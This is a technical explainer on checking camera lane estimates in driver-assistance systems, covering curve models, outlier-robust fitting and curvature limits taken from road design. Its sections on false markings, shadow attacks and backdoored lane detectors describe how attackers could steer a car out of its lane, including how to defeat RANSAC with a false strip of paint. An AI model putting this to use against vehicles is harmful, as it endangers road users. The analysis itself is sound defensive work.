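# Geometric plausibility checks and tracking filters for camera lane estimates

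## How a lane estimate steers the car and where the checks sit

A lane-keeping system steers a car, or corrects the driver's steering, to keep the car between the lines of its lane. *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), ISO's performance standard for such systems, describes a means of recognising the car's position in its lane and a means of influencing its sideways movement. Most production cars use a forward-facing camera to recognise the position. European Union law requires cars and vans to have an emergency version, which steps in only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. A United Nations regulation based on the EU rule entered into force on 11 January 2026, according to the database GlobalAutoRegs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) acknowledges that these systems work by detecting lane markings and does not require them to operate on roads without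 any.

Everything such a system does therefore depends on its lane estimate, which is the software's current estimate of the position and shape of the lane lines ahead. Cameras misread roads fairly often. A tar seam or a strip of old roadworks paint can look like a lane line, and worn paint can go undetected. Long before neural networks, engineers dealt with this by fitting curves shaped like roads, limiting curvature and lane width, and tracking the lane over time with filters that can reject sudden jumps. They designed these checks for accidental errors caused by lighting and paint. Security researchers have since shown that people can mislead the camera on purpose, and it is unclear how much the old checks help against such attacks.

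### From camera frame to steering command

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma, is a well-documented example of the whole chain. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) analyzed openpilot in order to attack it, working mainly with version 0.7.0 from December 2019.

A camera frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. The software crops it to the part that shows the road and passes it to a neural network, which returns the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path for the car. Each of the three is a row of 192 points one metre apart, with an uncertainty for the coordinates and a confidence score for the whole line. The network also receives 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame, so it does a little smoothing over time before any explicit filter runs.

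Because the points are noisy, the next step fits a third-degree polynomial to each row by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the points. A natural path for the software to follow is the one midway between the two lines. In the simple form Sato and colleagues use for their calculations, each coefficient of the path is the average of the matching coefficients for the left and right lines. openpilot also mixes in the path from the network, with weights that depend on confidence. Under plain averaging, an error in one line moves the path by half as much, so if the detected left line is a metre too far to the right, the path shifts half a metre to the right.

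A controller turns the path into a desired steering angle. openpilot 0.7.0 used model predictive control, which simulates the car a short way ahead and picks the steering that follows the path best. A final stage, running 100 times a second, moves the steering towards that angle by at most 0.25° per step. It takes five steps per camera frame, so one frame can change the steering by at most 1.25°. Sato and colleagues calculated that at 45 mph (72 km/h) this shifts the car by about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. A false lane therefore has to persist over multiple frames to do damage.

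The steering limit does not check the lane estimate, though, and it is fairly loose when an error persists. Under openpilot's limits, maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to make the car deviate sideways by one metre, according to comma's documentation page *Safety*.

The plausibility checks come earlier, between the detected points and the path. Cudrano, Mentasti and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control*, describe the traditional sequence as preprocessing, feature extraction, model fitting and line tracking, and a check can fit between nearly any two of these steps. The method in *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) tests each candidate line's angle and length right after detection, then predicts where the line should be from its location in the previous frame. Other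 checks test whether a fitted curve bends more sharply than a road can, or whether the pair of curves is a lane's width apart and roughly parallel. A tracking filter compares each new estimate with the ones before it.

Real systems use only some of these methods. Cudrano and colleagues search for a lost line near where they expect it, and they carry old line points along as the car moves, giving older points less weight. But they do not force the left and right lines to be parallel.

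openpilot has since left this chain behind. In the 2025 release *openpilot 0.10*, comma removed model predictive control from steering altogether, in training as well as on the road. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a network that still outputs lane lines, but only for display. A check on those lines would do nothing to the steering. The calculations and attacks that concern lane estimates apply to systems that steer by them, including openpilot as it was in 2019, and not to every car on sale.

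### Lateral offset, heading error and curvature

Put the origin at the front of the car on its centreline, let x run straight ahead and let y run to the left. This is the convention in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), the test procedure of the European car-safety rating programme. A lane line is then a curve:

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

The first coefficient, c₀, is the lateral offset, the sideways distance in metres between the car and the line. The slope c₁ gives the heading error, the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. For small angles, c₁ equals the heading error in radians but with the opposite sign, so it is negative when the car points to the left of the lane and the line runs off to the right. Curvature, one divided by the radius of a bend, is about 2c₂ at the car, and c₃ lets it change with distance. Cudrano and colleagues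 list the same three things as the essential inputs for steering: the car's position and orientation relative to the centreline, and the shape of the road ahead.

For a car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, c₀ is +1.8 m for the left line and −1.8 m for the right, so the average is zero. If the average is +0.2 m, the controller steers left until it returns to zero. If the car was already centred, it ends up 0.2 m left of centre while the estimate puts it in the middle of the lane.

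A better controller does not correct a false lane estimate. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) presents a controller designed to remove any lasting distance between the car and the lane centre on fast, tight bends. The camera supplies only lateral offset and heading. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts a state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, estimates the remaining quantities, and road curvature is treated as a disturbance. But the controller removes the distance to the estimated centre, so it would follow a false lane as accurately as a true one.

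A car travelling at speed v with a heading error of θ moves sideways at v·sin θ, which is about half a metre per second for each degree of error at motorway speed.

### Three ways to make the estimate wrong

A false marking is any pattern on the road, painted or not, that the detector mistakes for a lane line or that bends the lines it detects. It can add an extra line to the detector's output. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes shaped objects beside the road that leave bright patches inside a shadow, which detectors mistake for lane markings. The software then has more lines than it needs and must choose which two bound the lane. If it replaces a real line with the false one, the path moves by half the distance between them. Averaging all the lines does not avoid the problem. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial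 Attacks* (2021) compares attacks on four types of detector using an "expected road center", defined as the average of all detected lines weighted by their probabilities. An extra line to one side pulls that average towards it even when both real lines are still detected.

A real line can also disappear from the estimate because something covers it, it has faded, or the detector no longer responds to it. Such a line is a hidden marking. It leaves a gap in the estimate instead of a wrong value, and the harm depends on how the software fills that gap. For example, the software might use the other line plus an assumed lane width, or the lane as it was a moment ago.

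In the remaining case, the number of lines is right but their shape or position is wrong. The road patch that Sato and colleagues designed leaves the real lane lines visible but adds marks that look like dirt, which make the detected lines bend to one side. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants through doctored training images, so that the detector works normally until a chosen trigger comes into view. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) defines backdoor attacks that make the lines disappear, rotate them, shift them sideways, or straighten them so that a bend looks like a straight road.

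The sideways shift in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) moves every lane point by the same number of pixels. A pixel covers more road the farther away it lies, so on a flat road this shift turns the whole lane about the camera instead of sliding it sideways. In the coordinates above, it changes c₁ but not c₀. The lines keep their spacing and almost exactly their curvature, and the controller receives a heading error.

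### Impossible lanes and untrue ones

A plausibility check works on the lane estimate, not the pixels. For two fitted lines, its input is eight coefficients, perhaps with their recent history. If a false marking and a real road produce the same input, the check must give the same result for both.

Such a check can therefore reject only lane shapes that real roads don't have. It can reject a lane one metre wide, whatever caused the error, because no motorway has lanes that narrow. But if the estimate shows a gentle left bend where the road is straight, the check has to accept it, because a check strict enough to reject it would also reject thousands of real bends and switch the system off there. This leaves an attacker free to use any lane shape found on real roads.

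A filter that tracks the lane over time can reject an estimate that jumps half a metre between frames, because no car moves sideways that fast. A wrong estimate that drifts only as fast as the lane would in an ordinary bend is much harder to detect.

A defence that checks the image again could in principle catch a lane that is geometrically possible but untrue, because it can tell whether there is paint under the curve. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) cuts out a stabilised picture of each detected lane and uses a trained classifier to label it real or fake. The fakes in its training set are curves that start on a real lane and drift away from it with distance. Unlike the geometric checks, this defence has the weakness of relying on a learned model whose input shows the same road surface that the attacker controls.

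### How far is too far

An error in the estimate only matters if it moves the car, so the checks need a yardstick in metres and seconds. Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful if it brings a centred car to its lane line before the driver can react. The sideways movement this takes is the departure margin:

margin = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2

The vehicle is a Toyota RAV4, and its width is measured including the mirrors. The margin on each side is 0.735 m in a 3.6 m motorway lane and 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local lane. Both figures imply a vehicle width of 2.13 m. The local lane is three quarters as wide as the motorway lane but leaves well under half the margin.

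This measure is strict because it counts the mirrors. The European Commission and Euro NCAP both measure from the outer edge of the tyre, so a car whose tyres span 1.85 m would have 0.875 m to spare in the same motorway lane. Under the EU rule, the warning system may also wait until the tyre is 0.3 m past the inner edge of the marking. A car that reaches the margin is starting to leave its lane but has not yet collided with anything.

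The time limit of 2.5 seconds comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating their attack's effectiveness; in simulation, their patches needed less than one second on average. The figure is for braking in ordinary driving, but they apply it to steering because they argue that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as a normal driver is at the brake.

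The 2.5-second figure is best read as a convention. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts human response times between a fraction of a second and tens of seconds, depending on the person and the situation. Sato and colleagues themselves cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. A check that keeps the car in its lane for 2.5 seconds gives an alert driver a fair chance to react but does little to help an inattentive one.

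### The worked case

A single scenario is enough to compare the checks. A car starts in the middle of a straight motorway lane, pointing straight ahead and travelling at 110 km/h. Sato and colleagues simulated a similar motorway scenario, with the same lane width and a speed of 65 mph (105 km/h).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m |
| Vehicle width with mirrors | 2.13 m |
| Departure margin | 0.735 m |
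| Speed | 110 km/h, or 30.6 m/s |
| Camera rate | 20 frames a second |
| Distance travelled per frame | 1.53 m |
| Driver's reaction time | 2.5 s, or 50 frames, or 76 m of road |

A car that crosses the margin at a constant rate over 2.5 seconds drifts sideways at 0.29 m/s, or about 15 mm per frame. A constant heading error of 0.55° is enough to cause this. The drift is slow, but within the 0.2 to 0.6 m/s range that Euro NCAP uses in its lane-departure tests and the 0.1 to 0.5 m/s range in which the EU rule requires warnings.

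A real car cannot change heading instantly. If it starts straight and pulls to one side with constant sideways acceleration, it needs 0.24 m/s², about a fortieth of the acceleration of gravity, to cover the margin in time.

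## Clothoid and polynomial models of a lane line

A lane detector returns points, but most plausibility checks need a curve. The usual choice is a cubic, like the one openpilot fitted to its 192 points. A cubic suits roads because it approximates a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes at a constant rate along its length. Road designers put clothoids between straights and circular bends so that drivers can turn the wheel steadily instead of jerking it where the bend begins.

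### From curvature to a cubic

Let s be the distance along the lane line, starting beside the car. On a clothoid the curvature is

κ(s) = κ₀ + κ₁s

where κ₀ is the curvature beside the car and κ₁ is the change in curvature per metre. Many papers write c₀ and c₁ for these two numbers, which are not the polynomial coefficients c₀ and c₁ used earlier.

Curvature is the change of direction per metre, so integrating it gives the direction of the line relative to the car:

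θ(s) = ψ + κ₀s + κ₁s²/2

Here ψ is the direction at the start, which is the heading error with its sign reversed. A short step ds along the line moves forward by cos θ·ds and sideways by sin θ·ds. A second integration therefore gives the position:

x(s) = ∫ cos θ ds,  y(s) = y₀ + ∫ sin θ ds

These integrals have no closed solution. For small angles, however, the cosine is almost 1 and the sine is almost the angle itself in radians. Distance along the line is then nearly the same as distance ahead, and the result is a cubic:

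y(x) ≈ y₀ + ψx + κ₀x²/2 + κ₁x³/6

Ernst Dickmanns and Birger Mysliwetz used this approximation to track roads in 1992. Matching it to the polynomial lane model gives c₂ = κ₀/2 and c₃ = κ₁/6. *K-SMPC* (2023) uses this conversion in a steering controller.

The terms matter at very different distances. A curvature of 0.001 per metre, a bend of 1,000 m radius, moves the line sideways by 5 cm at 10 m ahead and by 1.25 m at 50 m. If the curvature grows from zero to that value over 100 m, the cubic term contributes 2 mm at 10 m and 21 cm at 50 m. Points near the car are therefore useful for estimating offset and heading but provide very little information about curvature. The software has to estimate curvature from the distant part of the image, where each pixel covers the most road.

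### How far the cubic can be trusted

The table compares the exact clothoid with the cubic at the same distance ahead for two bends that both begin straight and parallel to the car. The gentle bend tightens to a radius of 1,000 m over 100 m, and the tight bend reaches a radius of 100 m over 60 m.

| Bend | Distance along it | Change of direction | Exact sideways position | Error of the cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
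| Gentle | 100 m | 2.9° | 1.67 m | 1 mm |
| Tight | 30 m | 4.3° | 0.75 m | 1 mm |
| Tight | 60 m | 17.2° | 5.96 m | 12 cm |

For a clothoid that starts straight, the error is roughly 0.076·s·θ³, with θ in radians. Since θ grows with the square of the distance, the error grows with the seventh power of the distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the error by about 128. The cubic is therefore very accurate up to a limit, beyond which it quickly gets worse. *Long-range road geometry estimation using moving vehicles and road-side observations*, by Hammarstrand, Fatemi and colleagues, gives that limit as about 60 m ahead, or a 15° change of direction. *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017) also gives 15°.

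Hammarstrand and colleagues also simulated curvy highways made of two 100 m clothoids and found that the cubic could not describe them up to 200 m ahead. A more accurate approximation had an error of at most about 1 cm. They wanted to know whether the cubic's coefficients keep their physical meaning, so they gave it the true clothoid's parameters instead of refitting it as a camera does, which makes the test harsher.

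On a motorway, the approximation introduces an error of millimetres over the 76 m that the car in the worked case covers in 2.5 seconds. A bigger problem is that the coefficients are sensitive to noise. A line that changes over 50 m from a left bend of 1,850 m radius to a right bend of 926 m radius stays within 10 cm of a straight line over that distance, so a few centimetres of noise can make a straight road appear as an S-bend in the fitted model. Gackstatter, Thomas and colleagues also observed in *Stable Road Lane Model Based on Clothoids* that different curvature values can give similar shapes. When Hammarstrand and colleagues combine sensors, they sample the camera's polynomial at four distances and compare positions rather than coefficients.

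### Stiff and flexible curves

A cubic is one of several options, which differ mainly in how many numbers the software is free to choose.

| Model | Free numbers per line | Shapes it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | No bends |
| Parabola | 3 | One bend of nearly constant curvature |
| Cubic | 4 | One bend that tightens or opens, or a single S |
| N connected clothoids | N + 3 | Several bends in a row |
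| Cubic spline with N pieces | N + 3 | Several bends in a row |
| Basis curve | One per joint | Almost any smooth shape |

A spline is a chain of polynomials. The count in the table assumes that position, heading and curvature all match where two pieces meet, so each additional piece adds only one free number. *Map-Enhanced Ego-Lane Detection in the Missing Feature Scenarios* (2020) also mentions a hybrid model with a straight line close to the car and a clothoid farther out.

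Abramov, Bayer and colleagues (2017), in *A Flexible Modeling Approach for Robust Multi-Lane Road Estimation*, compared a single cubic with a cubic spline by fitting both to lane points up to 100 m ahead on a simulated road. The road has 200 m of straight followed by a double bend of four 50 m clothoids, along which the radius varies between 1,000 m and 100 m. The two models did equally well on the straight. In the double bend, the maximum error of the single cubic was about four times that of the spline, whose error stayed below 0.1 m throughout. Double bends like this are common at roadworks, and in a real recording of roadworks the spline also followed the yellow temporary markings.

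More flexible curves are also more sensitive to bad data. Abramov and colleagues describe straight lines and parabolas as very robust against measurement noise and splines as more sensitive to it. This sensitivity matters more when somebody has placed the bad data on purpose. No setting makes a curve flexible only for real markings, so a curve that can follow temporary yellow paint through a double bend can also follow a false marking through it. A stiff curve can follow neither, so it settles somewhere between the real line and the false one.

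Designers of neural detectors also have to choose a curve model. *GFSR* (2026) describes networks that output the coefficients of a polynomial or the control points of a Bézier curve or B-spline, and warns that small errors in these parameters can grow along the curve. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) uses Catmull-Rom splines because they pass through their control points, which B-splines generally do not.

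A carmaker may not get to choose the model. Camarda, Davoine and colleagues report in *Multisensor Tracking of Lane Boundaries based on Smart Sensor Fusion* that manufacturers usually buy ready-made cameras, and that a cubic for each boundary is a standard output. The camera that Hammarstrand and colleagues used also outputs a confidence value and a maximum valid distance. Software that receives only these outputs can check the cubic but cannot refit it to the detected points.

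### One clothoid per line

In most motorway models, several lines share one shape. Gackstatter and colleagues instead give each line its own clothoid and track eight lines, four on each side of the car. This helps at exits and turning lanes, where neighbouring lines diverge.

When the camera does not detect a line, the software constructs it from the next line closer to the car. The result can only be approximately parallel, because two clothoids with changing curvature are never exactly parallel. The ideal parallel curve has a known length, a known total change of direction and known curvatures at both ends, but a clothoid has only three parameters to meet these four conditions. The software therefore keeps the length and the change of direction, and adjusts the two curvatures by equal amounts until they are consistent with both.

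To test the model, the researchers ignored all detected lines for some seconds and let it continue on gyroscope and map data. At about 50 km/h in a city, it was less than 1 m off after 10 seconds. On a highway at about 130 km/h, it kept track for roughly nine seconds and detected a real lane change, but small steering corrections then caused it to report a false one. With a poor map, it reported several false lane changes. Filling in a hidden marking from a neighbouring line can also introduce errors, because any error in the neighbouring line carries over to the new one.

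### Basis curves

In *Probabilistic Lane Estimation using Basis Curves*, Huang and Teller use a much more flexible model. They start from a basis curve, a chain of short straight segments with a joint every metre, and describe any similar curve by its offset to the left or right of each joint, measured at right angles to the chain. Each joint adds one free parameter, so the lane can take nearly any shape.

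A model this flexible rules out few shapes, so false detections have to be rejected another way. Huang and Teller compare each newly detected piece of line with the existing estimate and discard it if the mismatch is among the largest 5% expected from ordinary noise. They tested this on 44 km of suburban and city driving, with a camera and a laser scanner. The method had a lane estimate ahead of the car for 71% of the distance, compared with 36% for their earlier method, which assumed a fixed lane width and rejected no outliers. Its error was also lower at every distance. It discarded tree shadows and a falsely detected kerb.

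Huang and Teller describe two accidental failures that an attacker could also cause. Long shadows nearly parallel to the road can pull the estimate away from the true line because they look too much like real lines. And if a wrong marking comes into view before the true one, the method settles on the wrong one and gives the true line little weight when it appears. An attacker could exploit both failures by painting a line almost parallel to the road where the camera will see it first.

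### Connected clothoids on snow-covered roads

Elster and Henrysson (2026) wrote *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations* as a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, supervised by engineers at Volvo's truck business. Following Hammarstrand and colleagues, they model the road ahead as connected clothoids, using five segments of 40 m. Position, heading and curvature match at every joint, so each segment adds only one parameter, its rate of curvature change. The estimate combines lane markings with road edges, barriers, map data and the paths of other vehicles, to which the software also fits clothoids.

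On a highway with good markings, the root mean square error stayed below 0.7 m even 150 m ahead. Using map data and other vehicles made little difference up to 50 m but improved the results beyond that.

Four drives on snowy rural roads were harder:

- With the left marking mostly visible, the right one mostly missing, little map data and no vehicles to follow, the error rose markedly with distance.
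- On a road with similar markings but more map data and some vehicles ahead, it was much lower.
- With the markings almost completely covered and neither map nor vehicles available, the error was large at every distance.
- On a road that looked similar but had a more consistently visible left marking, and map data for the second half, the error was low throughout.

According to the abstract, the method keeps a stable estimate even when road features are weak or unavailable. The third drive supports this claim only if another source takes over.

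Elster and Henrysson also had no independent survey of the roads, so they reconstructed the true centreline from the car's motion and its own lane detections. They say that their figures measure consistency, not absolute error. If a false marking had shifted the detected lines, the reference would have shifted too, and the measured error could still have been small. The thesis therefore provides very little evidence about false markings, although it is good evidence about hidden ones.

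### Fitting a curve to points that are partly false

Least squares minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a point 1 m from the curve counts a hundred times as much as one 10 cm away, and a few false points can pull the curve a long way.

One remedy is to give less weight to points far from the curve. *Robust Lane Marking Detection Algorithm Using Drivable Area Segmentation and Extended SLT* (2019) first finds a straight line and keeps only the points in a 40-pixel-wide band around it. It fits a parabola to these points by least squares, then repeats the fit with more weight on the points closest to the previous curve.

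The other common remedy is random sample consensus, or RANSAC. The software draws just enough points at random to define a curve, then counts the other points that lie within a set tolerance of it, called inliers. It repeats this and keeps the curve with the most inliers. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) runs RANSAC on points from a laser scanner and then applies least squares to the inliers to get a more accurate parabola. *Real-time stereo vision-based lane detection system* (2018) uses a variant that deletes the outliers after every draw and stops once 99% of the remaining points are inliers. This variant is fast, but an unlucky first draw can permanently delete good points.

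### Three false points out of ten

In this example, the detector returns ten points for the left line of the straight lane in the worked case, one every 5 m from 5 m to 50 m ahead. The first seven lie on the real line, but the last three, at 40, 45 and 50 m, lie on a strip of old roadworks paint 1 m to the left. The table shows how far each method's fitted curve is from the real line, with positive numbers to the left. RANSAC uses a tolerance of 8 cm and then fits the inliers by least squares.

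| Method | Error at 5 m | Error at 25 m | Error at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, straight line | −0.27 m | 0.24 m | 0.87 m |
| Least squares, parabola | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 1.19 m |
| Least squares, cubic | 0.08 m | 0.01 m | 1.16 m |
| Down-weighting, straight line | −0.29 m | 0.29 m | 1.00 m |
| RANSAC, straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RANSAC, cubic | −0.02 m | −0.04 m | 0.99 m |

With plain least squares, the straight line spreads the error over its whole length and tilts by 1.5°. The parabola and the cubic stay close to the real paint near the car and bend out to the false paint in the distance. Their error near the car appears later, as the car approaches the false paint.

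If the right line is correct, averaging the two lines halves the tilt to 0.7°. That is more than the 0.55° of the worked case, but the error would not last, because at 110 km/h the car passes the end of the strip after 1.6 seconds. The straight line is also too far right near the car, which pulls the steering the other way, so an attacker would need a longer strip.

Down-weighting does not help here. The calculation weights each point by the inverse of its distance from the previous line and repeats until the line stops moving. The first fit passes 13 cm from the false point at 50 m but 49 cm from the real point at 35 m, so the false point gets the higher weight. Points at the far end have a lot of leverage, so a method that starts with ordinary least squares starts with a line they have already tilted. The 40-pixel band in the 2019 method may help by removing such points beforehand, if the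 line at its centre is right.

RANSAC with a straight line solves the problem because the real line has seven inliers and no other line has more than three. RANSAC with a cubic can fail, because a cubic through the real points at 5, 20 and 35 m and the false one at 50 m passes within 7 cm of the other four real points. That gives it eight inliers, one more than the true line. Few draws of four points produce such a curve, so a short search may miss it, but a more thorough search is more likely to find it and return a worse result. The stiffness of the curve therefore accounts for part of the outlier rejection that people usually credit to RANSAC.

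A tighter tolerance is hard to justify at that range. Elster and Henrysson assume that, at equal confidence, the position of a marking is four times as uncertain 50 m ahead as it is beside the car. A weighted least-squares fit would then give the distant point one sixteenth of the weight of a near one. This is a sensible defence against false points far ahead, but it also delays the detection of real bends.

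### When most of the points are false

If the strip begins at 25 m instead, six of the ten points are false. RANSAC with a straight line then finds six inliers on the strip and only four on the real paint, so it moves the whole line 1 m to the left, including the first 20 m, where the camera still sees the real paint. If the right lane line is estimated correctly, the path moves by half a metre, about two thirds of the departure margin. A straight line fitted by ordinary least squares is more accurate near the car, with an error of only 5 cm at 5 m, though the error grows to 1.25 m at 50 m.

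RANSAC picks the largest group of points that fit the same curve, even if that group is not a majority. Where worn paint yields only a few scattered detections, the attacker's short but clean false strip can therefore form the largest group. Covering part of the real line makes this easier.

Software can also look for more than one curve. *Multi-instance robust fitting for non-classical geometric models* (2026) recovers two road curves from simulated data in which an earlier method finds only one. Recovering both would keep the real line as a candidate, but a separate step would be needed to choose which candidate to follow.

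*End-to-end Lane Detection through Differentiable Least-Squares Fitting* (2019) replaces these repeated fits with a neural network that learns to weight each point in the image, followed by a single weighted fit. It handles faded markings well in the published examples. But it has the same weakness as the classifier that labels lanes real or fake, because the attacker controls part of the network's input.

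All of these methods work only if the false points don't fit the same curve as the real ones. If an attack like Sato and colleagues' road patch bends the whole detected line into a smooth curve, there are no outliers to remove.

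## Curvature limits taken from road design

A false lane line may be smooth but still have an impossible shape. Roads for fast traffic do not turn sharply, and highway authorities publish the tightest bend they allow at each speed. A lane estimate on a motorway is almost certainly wrong if it bends more sharply than the limit for the road's speed.

### The tightest bend at a given speed

A car that takes a bend of radius R at speed v accelerates towards the inside of the bend at v²/R. Two things supply this acceleration. Most bends slope down towards the inside, so part of the car's weight pulls it inwards, and the grip of the tyres does the rest. Let e be the banking, meaning the rise of the road per metre of width, and f the side friction, meaning the sideways grip as a share of the car's weight. For the gentle banking of ordinary roads,

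v²/R = g(e + f)

where g is 9.81 m/s². With the speed V in km/h, v is V/3.6, and 3.6² × 9.81 is about 127. The minimum radius is therefore

R = V²/(127(e + f))

At 110 km/h, with 8% banking and a side friction of 0.11, a typical American design value for that speed, the minimum curve radius is 12,100/(127 × 0.19), or 501 m.

The design value of f is far below the value at which tyres slide. New tyres on wet concrete can supply an f of about 0.35 at 100 km/h. Designers use a lower value because drivers find strong sideways forces uncomfortable and because they want a margin for worn tyres and bad surfaces. The formula therefore describes how authorities build roads, and a car can follow a much tighter curve than the formula allows.

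Highways England's *CD 109 Highway link design* (2022), the British manual for motorways and other trunk roads, sets a "desirable minimum" radius of 1,020 m, with 5% banking, at a design speed of 120 km/h. Designers may go below this in steps, each to the value for the next lower design speed. Two steps down, the minimum at 120 km/h is 510 m, with 7% banking. Each design speed has an upper and a lower category, and a motorway in the lower category may go down a third step, to 360 m.

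Other manuals give similar figures. TxDOT's *Horizontal Alignment*, part of the Texas road-design manual, lists a minimum radius at 70 mph (113 km/h) of 552 m with 8% banking and 622 m with 6%. The German minimum for motorway-like roads designed for 100 km/h is 470 m. A limit of 500 m is therefore reasonable for the worked case.

### How fast the curvature may change

On the clothoid that leads into a bend, curvature rises by κ₁ per metre. A car's sideways acceleration is v²κ, so at constant speed it grows by v³κ₁ every second. Road designers call this growth q and limit it for comfort, which gives

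κ₁ ≤ q/v³

Highways England specifies that q, the rate at which centripetal acceleration increases along a transition curve, should not exceed 0.3 m/s³ and must not exceed 0.6 m/s³. Its manual gives the transition length in metres as L = V³/(46.7qR), where V is the speed in km/h and R is the bend radius in metres. The factor 46.7 is 3.6³, from converting km/h to m/s. At 110 km/h, a bend of 500 m radius needs a transition of 190 m if q is 0.3 m/s³ and 95 m if q is 0.6 m/s³.

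Two exceptions loosen the bound. First, if the formula gives a length above √(24R), designers should use √(24R), because longer transitions can leave flat areas that drain badly. The shorter transition can push q above 0.6 m/s³. Second, gentle bends need no transition. At a design speed of 120 km/h, a bend with a radius of 2,880 m or more may directly follow a straight, so its curvature changes in a single step.

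### Bounds on the fitted curve

The radius limit bounds κ₀, the curvature beside the car, and the transition rule bounds κ₁. The table uses the British radii two steps below the desirable minimum. At these radii the √(24R) rule sets the shortest transition, so the largest permitted κ₁ is 1/(R√(24R)).

| Design speed | Desirable minimum radius | Two steps below | Largest κ₀, per metre | Largest κ₁, per square metre |
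|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 1,020 m | 510 m | 0.0020 | 0.000018 |
| 100 km/h | 720 m | 360 m | 0.0028 | 0.000030 |
| 85 km/h | 510 m | 255 m | 0.0039 | 0.000050 |
| 70 km/h | 360 m | 180 m | 0.0056 | 0.000085 |
| 50 km/h | 180 m | 90 m | 0.0111 | 0.00024 |

For the worked case, a 500 m radius and a q of 0.6 m/s³ limit κ₀ to ±0.002 and κ₁ to ±0.000021. In the polynomial lane model, c₂ must then stay within ±0.001 and c₃ within ±0.0000035. The software should test the curvature at both ends of the visible line, since a clothoid's curvature is always greatest at one end. Neither bound restricts the polynomial's first two coefficients, the lateral offset and the heading.

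Noise makes the second bound hard to apply to a single frame. Suppose that all ten points in the earlier roadworks example belong to the real line, but each has an independent random error of 5 cm. A cubic fitted to them has a typical error in κ₁ of 0.000043, twice the bound, so the check would reject about six good frames in ten. It would also reject about one in ten for too much curvature beside the car. A parabola has a much smaller typical curvature error of 0.00017, a twelfth of the limit. A designer can fit a parabola instead, use more points or smooth the coefficients over several frames before testing them, though smoothing also delays the detection of real faults.

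In the original example, with three of the ten points on the roadworks strip, the decision is close. The fitted parabola has a radius of about 470 m, so a 500 m limit rejects it, but a limit loosened to 450 m to allow for noise would accept it. The cubic fitted to the same points has a κ₁ of 0.000065, three times the bound, but random noise alone often produces a value that large.

### Which speed the bound should use

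The design speed is the obvious choice because it determined the radius, but it is not normally available to the car. The speed limit is only a rough guide to it. On British urban roads, Highways England pairs a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) with a design speed of 60 km/h, and 60 mph (96 km/h) with 100 km/h. Elsewhere the gap can be wider, because authorities also lower limits for reasons unrelated to bends, such as noise or air quality. Using a limit of 80 km/h on a road designed for 100 km/h would lower the calculated minimum radius from about 350 m to about 230 m and make the check looser than necessary.

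The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) distinguishes the design speed chosen for a road from the "inferred" design speed of each bend, which is the highest speed at which a car on that radius and banking stays within the friction limit. The inferred speed would be the ideal input, but calculating it requires the true radius, which the check doesn't have. A detailed map could supply the radius. A simpler map that records only the type of road would also help in Germany, where draft motorway guidelines presented in *RAA* (Lippold, 2006) drop the separate design speed and tie each class of road to a fixed speed: 130 or 120 km/h for the highest class, then 100 and 80 km/h.

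That leaves the car's own speed, which is always available. The British radii two steps down all give a sideways acceleration, v²κ, of 2.1 to 2.2 m/s², so the software can apply the same limit at any speed. At 110 km/h, this limit gives a minimum radius of about 430 m.

The camera sees a bend before the driver has slowed down for it. A car that brakes from 110 km/h at 3 m/s² is down to 86 km/h after 60 m, and at that speed the same limit allows a radius of about 260 m. A bound based on current speed should therefore be strictest beside the car and loosen with distance, or it will reject the exit that the driver is about to take. But a few false points also distort the fit most in the far part of the curve.

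It seems best to base the curvature limit on the car's speed by default, and to apply a stricter limit where a reliable map places the car on the main carriageway of a motorway. This placement must be correct, because the slip road starts only a lane's width away.

### Lawful roads outside the limits

Even fast dual carriageways have bends that a strict curvature check would reject. In *Frequency and Safety of Small Radii on Motorway-like Roads*, Holzwarth (2022) examined 174 km of such roads around Stuttgart, with 212 bends. Fifteen had a radius below 650 m. Two of these, at 400 m and 450 m, were below the current German minimum of 470 m, and three were at exactly 500 m. A 500 m limit would reject the first two and, with any noise in the estimate, the other three about half the time. To pass all five reliably, the limit would have to be well below 400 m.

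The German minimum radius for these roads has also changed over time, from 800 m in 1959 to 500 m in 1984, 450 m in 1995 and 470 m from 2008. Holzwarth found that nine of the fifteen tightest bends had higher accident costs than the rest of their route, and recommends that future guidelines exclude radii below 650 m. A stricter guideline would make new roads easier to check, but cars must also handle existing roads.

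Other parts of the network are much tighter:

- Slip roads and the loops that connect motorways have their own, lower design speeds. Highways England allows steeper banking on loops than the usual maximum of 7%, and requires wider lanes where the radius is between 90 and 150 m.
- Roundabouts need low speeds to work, so TxDOT lists them separately from ordinary roads. Its table for slow urban streets goes down to a radius of about 13 m at 15 mph (24 km/h).
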